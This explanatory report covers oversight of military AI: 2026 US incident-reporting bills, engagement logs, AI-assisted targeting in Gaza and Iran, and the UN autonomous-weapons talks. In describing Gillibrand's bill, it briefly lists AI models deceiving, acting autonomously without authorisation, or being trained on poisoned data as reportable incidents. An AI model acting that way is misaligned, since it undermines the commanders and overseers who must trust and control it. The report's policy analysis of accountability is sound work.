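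The Pentagon created a policy office for civilian harm and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which was meant to help commands learn from past cases. Congress wrote the centre into law. In 2025, under Hegseth, the Pentagon began dismantling both. According to DefenseScoop, Gallego asked in his letter whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon body for autonomous weapons, had any staff dedicated to analysing civilian harm.

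### The offices responsible for monitoring

The directive requires the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to monitor and evaluate AI in autonomous weapons and advise the defense secretary about it. The same office leads the Pentagon's work on "responsible AI", a programme meant to make AI safe and trustworthy and so speed its adoption. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined that programme. In February 2026, officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department.

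*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) cites GAO's finding that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts for responsible AI that month. In April, 29 of the programme's 64 planned efforts were still incomplete. Its coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because staff were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. GAO recommended that the office address the staff shortage and give the council a formal charter.

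GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten selected projects cannot represent all 378. The ten posts are not specifically for monitoring weapons, but three people could not routinely check field data from hundreds of systems.

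The office has also moved down the hierarchy. According to GAO, it reported to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons for development. If monitoring revealed a fault in an approved design, the office would be reporting it to someone who had approved that design.

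The chief tester's office has shrunk too, after Hegseth ordered a cut from 94 staff to 46 in May 2025. The Pentagon's next budget request proposed reducing the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Unless Congress rejects that proposal, the office will have less capacity to set data standards as the Pentagon expands its use of these weapons. A planned Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach its initial capability by October 2027 (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

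### Who could demand an engagement log

Within the department, the chief tester could most directly require the services to keep engagement logs and hand them over. Federal law entitles the chief tester to any Pentagon records needed for the office's work, and the directive lets the chief tester set standards for data collection after fielding. The office is independent of the services that own the weapons, but it is part of the department and depends on the defense secretary for staff.

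The Pentagon's inspector general can also demand records. The defense secretary may block an investigation that touches on sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but must give Congress the reasons. The AI office has a mandate to monitor weapons, but the directive doesn't explicitly entitle it to a military service's logs.

GAO is outside the department and examined engagement records when it checked the Army's claims about Patriot after the Gulf War. It can sue an agency that withholds records, with exceptions for some intelligence material, but it mostly works on questions from Congress, and its recommendations are not binding. The defense committees have more power. They can subpoena a log, examine it in a closed session and write conditions into the next defense act. GAO or the chief tester could provide the technical help they would need to read the log.

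The committees would first have to know which log to ask for. If the battery in the hypothetical port shoot-down were American, the four deaths would probably attract press attention and lead to a civilian-harm assessment, and a committee could then demand the log. If the operator had not fired, the classifier would have made the same mistake, but none of the laws on autonomous weapons would require anyone to tell Congress. The battery could then overwrite the log, since the directive sets no retention period.

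## The US proposals of 2026 for reporting autonomous weapon incidents

Several bills from 2026 would close part of this gap. Democratic senators proposed four of them. Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682) would create a central repository of incidents. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act (S. 4697), has stricter rules on logs. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, concentrates on approving weapons and re-approving them later. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) deals partly with the companies that supply AI models to the Pentagon. In the Republican-led House, a subcommittee drafted its own incident programme as section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for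 Fiscal Year 2027*.

A hypothetical event helps to compare the proposals. An American drone is hunting for missile launchers near a town, in a mode that lets it choose and attack targets while an operator watches. Its software mistakes an ambulance for a launcher and locks on. The operator recognises the ambulance on the video feed and aborts the attack with four seconds left. Nobody is hurt, and the ambulance driver never learns of it. The drone has stored the video, the classifier's scores and the operator's command.

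### Which events count

Kelly's bill would clearly cover the ambulance. The defence secretary would have to require reports of malfunctions that affect the use of force, anomalous weapon behaviour, and failures in how people and machines interact that weaken an operator's control. Another clause covers cases where a system selected a target "inconsistent with commander intent or rules of engagement", whether or not anyone fired. The clause applies to AI that only recommends targets and has no exemption for air defence, so a mislabelled aircraft would count even if an air-defence crew held fire.

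The outer limit of the repository is less clear. It would cover "operational incidents" involving any AI the Department uses, but the bill does not define that phrase. For example, a supply officer might not know whether to report software that ordered the wrong spare parts.

Schiff's bill would create a separate repository for operational incidents, weapon failures and unintended weapon behaviour. The bill does not mention near misses, but a weapon locking onto an ambulance without firing is unintended behaviour.

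Section 1501 defines a "covered AI incident" as one in which an AI system caused unintended harm, operated outside its approved limits, materially degraded a mission, or behaved in a way that "could have resulted in significant" harm under reasonably foreseeable circumstances. The ambulance fits this last definition, since it is easy to foresee a tired operator missing a vehicle's markings. The House programme would also start earlier in a weapon's life than Kelly's, because it covers development and testing. If the same drone had locked on to a mock ambulance at a test range, that would probably count too. So would an exploitable weakness that nobody had yet exploited, which the draft calls a "covered AI vulnerability".

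Gillibrand's bill is mainly about the security and behaviour of AI models. Its covered incidents include the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), foreign attempts to get at a model, poisoned training data, and "materially concerning model behavior" such as deception or unauthorised autonomous action. A mistaken target lock would count only if someone judged it materially concerning and the supplier had not already disclosed the problem. Companies that supply frontier models, meaning large general-purpose models that the secretary designates as important to national security, would have to report incidents. The maker of a small vision classifier for drones would not normally have to.

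A bipartisan Senate bill of October 2026 also focuses on suppliers. It would direct the defence secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026).

Coons and Reed's bill would require a monitoring regime before a weapon enters service, to detect changes in its surroundings, data or use that could make it fail. The bill does not define an incident. The monitoring requirement closely follows the Pentagon's existing directive, but a statute would be harder for a defence secretary to discard.

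### Who would report, and how fast

Of the four Democratic bills and section 1501, only Gillibrand's bill sets a fixed deadline for reporting an incident. A contractor would have 72 hours to report stolen weights, foreign intrusion, a compromised supply chain or poisoned data, and seven days to report an exploitable flaw or concerning behaviour. The report would go to the under secretary for research and engineering. The Pentagon would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees, and the same limit would apply to incidents it discovered itself.

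Section 1501 requires "prompt" reporting, while Kelly's bill lets the defence secretary set the timetable. Schiff's bill puts the Pentagon's chief tester in charge of the repository but doesn't explicitly order units to send anything to it. If all these bills became law as drafted, a unit would have no fixed deadline for reporting that its drone had locked on to an ambulance, while a company would have three days to report a stolen model.

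Every official who would receive these reports works for the defence secretary. Kelly's bill requires the secretary to follow aviation safety reporting "to the extent practicable", but it provides no independent intermediary like NASA. Schiff's choice of the chief tester comes closer to this, since that office is independent of the armed services.

The official in charge of the House programme would have the most power to act. This official would sort incidents by whether they needed a response from the whole Department, one weapons programme or the local unit. A Department-wide incident would require a written plan of correction. The system could not go back into use until someone confirmed that the unit or programme had carried out any measures in the plan, so the official could in effect keep a weapon out of use.

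If the official treated the ambulance incident as a local matter, the section would require no correction plan and every other drone with the same classifier could keep flying, but if the official saw a fault in the classifier, the whole fleet might have to stop.

### Protection for people who report

The drone operator in the example did well, but suppose the drone was near the town because he had entered the wrong search area. An honest report would expose his mistake.

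Section 1501 would protect him only in part. The programme is supposed to emphasise "non-punitive reporting", and the Department could not punish someone who reported in good faith "on the basis of that report alone". But it could punish him using other evidence, such as the drone's log, which would show the wrong search area. The section also requires a way to share logs quickly with incident analysts, and it does not bar commanders from using those logs for discipline. The aviation rule protects reporters more, because a timely report to NASA can spare a pilot the penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source.

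The House draft covers employees of contractors and subcontractors, but it bars only the Department from retaliating against them. An engineer whose own company dismissed her for reporting a fault would have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

Kelly's bill would let operators raise concerns about a weapon's reliability or its controls "without fear of reprisal". This channel is separate from the repository, and the bill does not promise the same protection to people who file mandatory incident reports. Schiff's bill goes further by requiring procedures for anonymous complaints and confidential reports about military AI. Confidentiality would not cover significant misconduct, including violations of law. That exception is reasonable, but an operator who had nearly attacked an ambulance might not know in advance whether his report would stay confidential.

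### What the weapon would have to record

Kelly and Schiff used almost the same words for the engagement log. A weapon would have to record target selection data, "decision logic" and the operator's actions in enough detail for a later review of whether its use complied with the rules. Kelly's version requires this only "to the maximum extent practicable". Schiff's has no such qualification and also requires records of the actions of the commander accountable for the engagement.

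Neither list mentions what the operator saw, so a weapon could meet either requirement as written and investigators could still have to guess what its operator had looked at, as they did with the senior officers on the Vincennes. The term "decision logic" is also hard to apply to a classifier that learned from data, because it may have no readable rule to store. The Pentagon would have to decide whether storing the model's version number and confidence scores was enough.

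The bills may also fail to preserve records of aborted attacks. Both require records good enough for a "post-engagement review", but when the operator aborted, there was arguably no engagement to review. The drone would already have been recording when he intervened, but a unit might conclude that it could delete the file. Kelly's bill would then require a report on the ambulance without clearly requiring the unit to keep the evidence behind it. A retention period for aborted attacks would solve this, but neither bill contains one.

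Schiff's log rule has large exemptions. It would not apply to systems that only defend against incoming munitions when there is too little time for a person to authorise each shot, provided death or serious injury is not reasonably foreseeable. Lawyers could dispute whether this exemption covers a missile-defence battery near a busy air route. The rule also exempts systems whose sole purpose and outcome is to identify potential targets. The exemptions do not apply to the section that creates the repository, so an incident could belong in the repository even if no one had to keep a log.

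The HALO Act would make a weapon's technology and data sources auditable by Department personnel with the necessary clearance. Senior officials would have to confirm that a weapon had secure logging before it entered service. The secretary would also report each year on missing infrastructure for tracing, auditing and forensic work on military AI. These reports might show whether the Department could read its logs.

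Gillibrand's bill explicitly covers record retention but gives no minimum period. Before approving AI for a high-consequence use, a senior official would have to ensure that the system had logging and retention "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review". High-consequence uses include software that recommends targets for lethal operations, so the rule would cover decision-support systems that Schiff's bill may leave out through its exemption for identification tools. Section 1501 would help analysts obtain logs but would not require any system to create them.

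### What Congress would see

| Text | Must someone report the ambulance? | Who receives the report? | What reaches Congress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Yes | A repository under the defence secretary | A classified briefing on trends, twice a year |
| Schiff | Unclear; it fits the repository, but no clause orders units to report | The chief tester | Accounts of critical incidents twice a year, probably without this one |
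| Coons and Reed | No | Nobody | An annual report on how the Pentagon is applying the law |
| Gillibrand | Only if it counts as concerning model behaviour | The under secretary for research and engineering, if a contractor reports it | Notice within seven days, if it counts |
| House, section 1501 | Yes | An official whom the defence secretary chooses | Yearly counts and trends, in unclassified form |

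None of these five texts would send the drone's log to anyone outside the Department.

Kelly's briefings would go to the defence committees and cover trends, systemic risks and corrections. The Pentagon could report "several target-recognition errors" without disclosing that one involved an ambulance. His bill would also require a summary of the autonomous weapons in development or in service, first within a year and then every six months. The existing annual report omits those in service.

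Schiff's bill would give Congress more detail about fewer events. The reports would go to the armed services, intelligence and judiciary committees and would include "a detailed accounting of any critical incidents". The bill's examples are civilian casualties, damage to civilian objects and other unintended effects inconsistent with the law of armed conflict. An aborted attack has no such effects, but the committees might still hear about the ambulance as a "failure mode" if the Pentagon considered the mission significant enough for an after-action report.

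The House programme's yearly report would have to be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, but the draft does not require anyone to publish it. The report would also give incident counts without exposure data, meaning data on how much the weapons were used. If reported incidents rose from 40 to 120 in a year, a reader could not tell whether the weapons had become worse, the military had used them three times as much, or more operators had started to report.

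Approvals under the bill from Coons and Reed would expire after three years, which would force a fresh review of older weapons, including some that the current directive exempts. The bill would also give Congress a stronger power, though not over incidents. The secretary could exempt a weapon that no one continuously supervised after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, but would first have to notify the defence committees, and an objection from any one of them within 30 days would block the exemption. A committee could better judge whether to object if it knew about the weapon's near misses, but the bill gives it no right to that information.

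Gillibrand's bill would ban autonomous weapons apart from a few categories, mostly defensive or non-lethal. Congress would have to pass a joint resolution before the military could field any other kind, so this drone might never have endangered the ambulance. An authorisation would last three years, and to renew it the secretary would have to certify that the weapon had operated within its approved limits, which would be hard to do honestly without good engagement logs.

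Even the vaguest of these reports could help a committee identify which log to request. After a briefing on target-recognition errors, for example, its staff could ask which weapon was involved and demand the recordings, if the unit still had them.

### Objections

Units in combat have little time to write reports. Suppose the military used 200 drones of this type and each made one wrong lock a week. Kelly's bill would produce more than 10,000 reports a year from that type alone, far more than the Pentagon's small responsible-AI staff could read.

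The number of reports is more manageable than it looks. NASA's aviation system has received an average of about 46,000 a year. A drone that already stores its classifier's scores could also fill in most of the form automatically, and because the House draft sorts events into three levels, the central office would not have to investigate every one. A commander would presumably want to know anyway if their drones locked on to the wrong vehicle 200 times a week. Kelly's definition still needs a clearer lower limit, or reports of trivial errors could bury the important ones.

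A second worry is that oversight would slow the military's adoption of AI. The drafters clearly considered this. Coons and Reed made it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence", and the House draft that contains section 1501 also sets a target of putting new AI models on the Department's platforms within 30 days of their public release.

The worry is justified for some clauses. Kelly would require the chief tester to certify weapons that can attack without human supervision, with retests after significant software updates, but that office has lost much of its staff. Schiff would have the Pentagon review every AI-enabled weapon already in use and "immediately cease all use" of any that it could not certify as compliant. The same clause also requires a justification for any continued use, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon could keep such a weapon in service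 during a war.

Incident reporting itself causes much less delay, because it starts once a system is running. It also matters more when approval is fast, because a model that reaches users within 30 days of its release has had little time for military testing, so its users will find more of its faults. Under the House programme, only a serious report would stop a system, and the rule is meant to ground systems such as a drone that attacks ambulances.

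Secrecy is a harder problem, because records of near misses reveal ways to fool a weapon. An enemy who learned that the drone confused ambulances with missile launchers could disguise launchers as ambulances, or drive real ambulances into its path to provoke an atrocity. Kelly proposes classifying the briefings and applying the usual security rules to the repository. That would protect the weapon, but outsiders would get only a short account from the organisation that made the mistake, much as they did after the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003.

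Unclassified totals, as in the House draft, would reveal little to an enemy. Congress could have reviewers who already hold clearances, such as those at GAO, examine the details. None of the incident clauses gives GAO a role, but its general powers would let it ask for the repository's contents.

Better reporting would not guarantee repairs either. Before the 2003 shoot-downs, the military already knew that its system for telling friend from foe was weak, and a repository would only have collected more reports of that weakness. The House requirement to confirm corrections before a system returns to use is the only clause in these texts aimed directly at getting known weaknesses repaired.

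### The annual defence bill

Military policy bills seldom pass on their own, so their sponsors usually try to add them to the annual defence bill. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) tracks the House and Senate versions of that bill for 2027, H.R. 8800 and S. 4784.

The House subcommittee's draft of section 1501, dated 19 May 2026, would write the incident programme into permanent law, but would require yearly reports to Congress only from 2027 to 2031. A companion clause, section 1513, would make the Pentagon revise its autonomous-weapons directive to cover AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about the use of force, and to include requirements for testing and auditability.

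The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its version, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), on 15 June, and it included an incident repository. Kelly, Gillibrand and Reed sit on that committee. The repository overlapped with the House programme, and negotiators could have kept either, merged them or dropped both.

Advocates mostly made a broader case. *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), urged both armed services committees to leave the final decision on using lethal autonomous weapons to members of the armed forces. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for provisions to protect safety, ethics and the Department's legal obligations. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes a year of public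 disagreements and frustrations between Congress and the Pentagon.

The compromise text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, is dated 8 December 2026. It is unclear whether the text keeps the Senate's incident repository or section 1501. Neither appears among its provisions on procurement or research, but this is weak evidence that they were dropped, because the House had placed its programme in the title on cyberspace. Negotiators would normally record what they dropped in the joint explanatory statement that accompanies the bill.

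Some related provisions survived in some form. Section 219 has the same title as a House clause that would add at least three weapon platforms to a trial of near-real-time monitoring. Section 212 concerns the chief tester's deputies and the availability of that office's annual reports. Section 217 refers to a "test and evaluation repository". In the House draft, this was a directory of places to test weapons, not the repository Kelly proposed.

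The separate Senate bills will lapse if lawmakers do not pass them before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

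## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran, and the duty to investigate

The American bills differ on whether software that only recommends targets needs a log. Israel and the United States have both used such software in large air campaigns. A person formally approved the strikes in Gaza and Iran, so the software served as decision support. Investigators can learn what a bomb hit from witnesses and wreckage, but they usually need the military's own records to learn what the software recommended, what evidence it displayed and how long the person looked before approving.

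### Lavender and the Gospel

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed them for *'Lavender'* (April 2024), which +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner site Local Call published. All six had served during the war in Gaza and been involved in using AI to generate targets.

In their account, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It was trained on data about known members and searched for people who resembled them. Officers could lengthen or shorten the list of potential targets by changing the minimum score for inclusion. At its longest, the list held about 37,000 people.

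The army approved wide use of Lavender's list about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred names by hand and judged 90 percent of them correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. This estimate is uncertain mainly because staff could only compare the list with other intelligence, which might also be wrong. Sampling error is a smaller problem, since with 400 names it would be only about three percentage points either way. Staff were also checking for a link to Hamas, which does not by itself make someone a lawful target, because Hamas also ran Gaza's civil administration.

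Officers told Abraham that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that pace, one person could approve the entire list in about 206 hours. The officers also said that after strikes on junior militants the army stopped checking who had died, which had been routine in earlier wars. If so, the army was not collecting the data it needed to learn how often Lavender was wrong in practice.

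The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. In a November 2023 statement on its website, the Israeli military said the system used AI to produce targets quickly and that an analyst reviewed its recommendations. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview that year that during the 2021 war the army's targeting system had generated 100 targets a day in Gaza, where analysts had once found 50 a year. These figures don't include an error rate, which could be determined only by checking what the buildings contained.

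The military disputed the officers' account of Lavender. It told the Guardian, which published Abraham's findings at the same time, that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts had to verify each target independently.

A week later, in *IDF colonel discusses 'data science magic powder' for locating terrorists* (2024), the Guardian described a 2023 lecture by an officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency. He explained how a machine-learning tool had ranked people by their similarity to known militants during the 2021 war, and said that humans made the final decisions. The lecture makes the military's general denial hard to accept, but it does not show how analysts used Lavender two years after that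 war.

A log could settle much of this if it recorded each person's score, the threshold in force that day, the times when an analyst opened and approved the file, and any other intelligence the analyst consulted in between. If the median review lasted 20 seconds, the officers were right about the pace. If analysts regularly consulted other intelligence before approving a file, the military's account would look much stronger. The military has not published any such data.

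### What investigators and courts could obtain

The Israeli military examines suspicious strikes through its General Staff Fact-Finding Assessment Mechanism, which it set up in 2014. Its members come from outside the chain of command under review. They collect material and pass it to the Military Advocate General, the military's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. The Military Advocate General's office also advises commanders on the legality of operations, so it may have to judge strikes that followed its own advice.

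Few of these inquiries have produced a public result. Action on Armed Violence, a British research charity, traced 52 Israeli military inquiries that the English-language press had covered since October 2023. In August 2025 it reported that 88 percent had closed without a finding of fault or had no known outcome. The sample leaves out inquiries that press coverage missed, and unresolved cases may still end in charges.

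In one case the military showed a foreign official part of the raw record. On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars belonging to the charity World Central Kitchen and killed seven aid workers. Within days, the mechanism blamed human mistakes, citing misidentification and breaches of procedure, and the army dismissed two officers. The mechanism's published findings gave no sign that AI had selected the cars. Australia, which had lost a citizen, sent Mark Binskin, a former chief of its defence force. The Israeli military had no obligation to show him the drone video, but let him watch it without sound, so he could not hear what the operators said as they chose each car.

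Israel's Supreme Court held in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings that after an attack on a civilian suspected of taking part in hostilities, the state must independently investigate how accurately it had identified the target. If Lavender had flagged that person, the state would find it hard to meet this standard without the score and the evidence behind it. The judgment does not give relatives a right to read the investigation file.

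The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, came closest to protecting the records. In January 2024, in South Africa's genocide case against Israel, it ordered Israel to preserve evidence related to the allegations. That order could cover targeting records, though it did not name them. In May the court ordered Israel to let UN-mandated investigators into Gaza. The court has no inspectors to check whether anyone has deleted a file. It can ask a state to produce a document, but if the state refuses, the court's statute only provides for it to take formal note of the refusal. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the judges declined to demand unredacted minutes of a Yugoslav defence council and decided the case without them.

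The International Criminal Court (ICC), which prosecutes individuals, issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Israel is not a member of the court and does not cooperate with it. Even members may withhold evidence that concerns their national security, and most governments would say that targeting logs do. The prosecutor can still use witnesses, leaked files and material from other states, so insiders like Abraham's sources could matter more in a trial than any formal request for evidence.

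### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that American forces were using AI tools to sort through large amounts of data. He said people always made the final decision on what to strike.

A week earlier the Washington Post had identified the main tool as the Maven Smart System, targeting software from the company Palantir, and reported that it used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the system had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. American officials had been more specific about an earlier campaign. In 2024 a Central Command official told Bloomberg that Maven's image recognition had helped find targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria.

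On the first day of the war, a missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials reported more than 150 deaths, most of them children. President Trump at first blamed Iran. On 11 March, the New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base, and officers had taken the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Hegseth then said a general from outside Central Command would lead the full investigation.

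More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth to ask whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had checked the result. Officials had told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than AI. That may be right, but the two are hard to separate in a case like this. If the software had presented the agency's old entry as a current target, the mistake would have involved both people's failure to update the entry and software that made it look current. A log could record the date of the entry, whether the screen displayed that date, and whether anyone had opened a recent satellite image. The annual civilian-casualty report to Congress would not supply these details, since it does not have to mention AI.

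| Claim | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Israel used the Gospel to produce targets | The military's own statement | Established |
| Lavender flagged up to 37,000 people, with a 10 percent error rate and reviews of about 20 seconds | Six anonymous officers | Alleged; the military disputes how the system worked |
| US forces used AI tools in the Iran war | Central Command's commander | Established |
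| Maven, with Claude, proposed hundreds of targets in Iran | Unnamed sources in the press | Reported, without a public record to check it against |
| AI selected the school in Minab | A question from members of Congress | Not shown; officials thought it unlikely |

### When a state must investigate

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 oblige every state to search for people suspected of "grave breaches", such as wilful killing, and bring them before a court, and to suppress lesser violations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, considers that customary law also requires states to investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces. Additional Protocol I of 1977 requires commanders to report breaches to the authorities, but Israel, the United States and Iran have not ratified it.

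These duties begin when a violation is suspected, and a mistaken strike is not always a violation. An attack that kills civilians can be lawful if the attackers took feasible precautions and reasonably believed they were hitting a military target, so an officer who trusted a wrong recommendation might have committed no crime. Whether that trust was reasonable depends on what the officer knew about the software's error rate and what the screen displayed. The state would need the log to find out whether it had a duty to open a criminal investigation.

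*Guidelines on Investigating Violations of International Humanitarian Law* (Lubell, Pejic and Simmons, 2019), published by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a research institute, addresses this by starting with an assessment. Its sixteen guidelines recommend that armed forces record their operations, secure evidence quickly, report incidents up the chain of command and assess credible allegations from any source. If there are reasonable grounds to suspect a war crime, a criminal investigation should follow. An administrative inquiry can examine other possible violations, including faults in training or procedure.

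The guidelines are not binding, and they address military operations in general. A force that wanted to apply them to decision-support software would have to decide for itself which outputs to store and for how long. It would also need to review many strikes together. If a classifier were wrong one time in ten, an investigator who examined a single strike might find that the analyst had followed the rules and close the case. Finding the fault would require comparing hundreds of recommendations with what the strikes hit.

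Human rights law can impose a separate duty to investigate deaths. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had a duty to investigate an airstrike that a German colonel ordered near Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2009. It found that Germany's investigation had been adequate. The court has no jurisdiction over Israel, the United States or Iran.

None of these rules gives an outside body the right to see an engagement log. The Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians, comes closest. It requires an enquiry into an alleged violation if a party to the conflict asks for one, but the parties must agree on the procedure, and an army at war is unlikely to open its targeting records to the enemy. Protocol I created a standing International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which can investigate only if the states involved have accepted its authority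 in advance or consent to the particular case. It carried out its first investigation in 2017, into an explosion that had killed a paramedic in eastern Ukraine.

A targeting log can reveal which informant supplied a name or show an enemy how to fool the software, so states have reasons to keep it secret. The laws of war have no equivalent of civil aviation's Annex 13, which gives investigators access to recordings but restricts other uses.

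### What the UN drafts proposed

The main forum for new rules is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts met in Geneva to draft "elements" of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group, which worked by consensus, so one state could block any sentence in the draft.

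The 18 December 2025 draft of the *Rolling text* (2025), from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), affirmed in a section on accountability that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Under the draft, states should give operators understandable interfaces, guidance and training. They must also have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations of the law of war.

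The clause was a weak reporting rule. It excluded lawful accidents, and it excluded near misses unless they might have involved a violation. It set no deadline, and the word "internal" meant that a report could stay within the ministry. The draft also did not require anyone to keep records of engagements, so even an honest investigator might find little to examine.

A later draft, from July 2026, went further by requiring autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable in its paragraph 39(c), according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A state could hardly trace an engagement without some kind of log, although "traceable" does not specify what to store or who may read it. The ICRC wanted to keep this language and proposed two additions that did not concern records: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people,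 and a rule limiting the others to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

The accountability language came under pressure in the last week. An automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records In den Bosch telling delegates on 3 September that some of them did not accept the terms in paragraph 39 as agreed law, and that he had added clarifications. He said he had also cut paragraph 46 to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". He did not say what paragraph 46 covered, but it was probably the clause on internal investigations. That clause had come last in the December draft, and the elements in the July draft ended at paragraph 46.

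The group adopted its final report on 4 September. In den Bosch later summarised it at a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed measures on responsibility and accountability, and measures to reduce risk, which are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects.

Another United Nations transcript records that, before the adoption, Türkiye said it accepted the report on the understanding that nothing in it required states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Türkiye did not mention engagement logs, but a state that took the same view could hand over a log and withhold the software needed to interpret it.

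The report's definition would also leave out much of the software used in Gaza and Iran. Paragraph 25 covers weapons and components that together can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", so software like Lavender or Maven does not fit if a person has to approve each strike. The boundary is less clear when systems are networked. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis by Aurel Sari, notes that the definition depends on what a combination can do. Read literally, the definition could cover a sensor or an analytical program merely because it might feed data to an autonomous weapon. On that reading, a targeting database could fall under the definition once an army connected it to a drone that could attack by itself, even though the database had not changed.

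Weapons that do fit the definition may leave no log. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) points out that when jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator, nobody can verify afterwards what the drone saw or targeted. It describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The drone's operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Forensic analysis showed that the drone had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercial Nvidia chip.

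Investigators could learn this much by examining the drone itself, but a one-way attack drone tends to destroy its memory on impact and cannot transmit a log through jamming. The most dependable records for such weapons are those made before launch, such as the software version, the target categories and the area the operators set. The UN drafts did not require states to keep these records either. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that the final report puts no responsibility on the companies that build the systems, though they may be the only ones able to explain why a classifier failed.

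### The review conference of November 2026

A majority of states supported a treaty. By early September, more than 70 states backed the elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 in favour of binding rules. Austria argued at the preparatory meeting that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would resolve nothing, and complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also found that the final text understated the progress of the talks, but considered it sufficient to start negotiations.

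Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, that such weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Türkiye opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. Britain and China took positions in between. Britain wanted a broadly supported mandate that built on the report, and China wanted one that every party could accept.

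The claim that existing law is enough has some merit for the conduct of attacks, because the rules against targeting civilians apply whatever technology is used. It is much weaker for record-keeping, because although existing law can require a state to investigate a strike, no treaty requires the state to keep the data needed to investigate a software failure.

The conference met from 16 to 20 November and overran into the early hours of Saturday. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened. Most states had backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday this had become a "framework protocol", and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both,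 and by half past three they were gone. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition.

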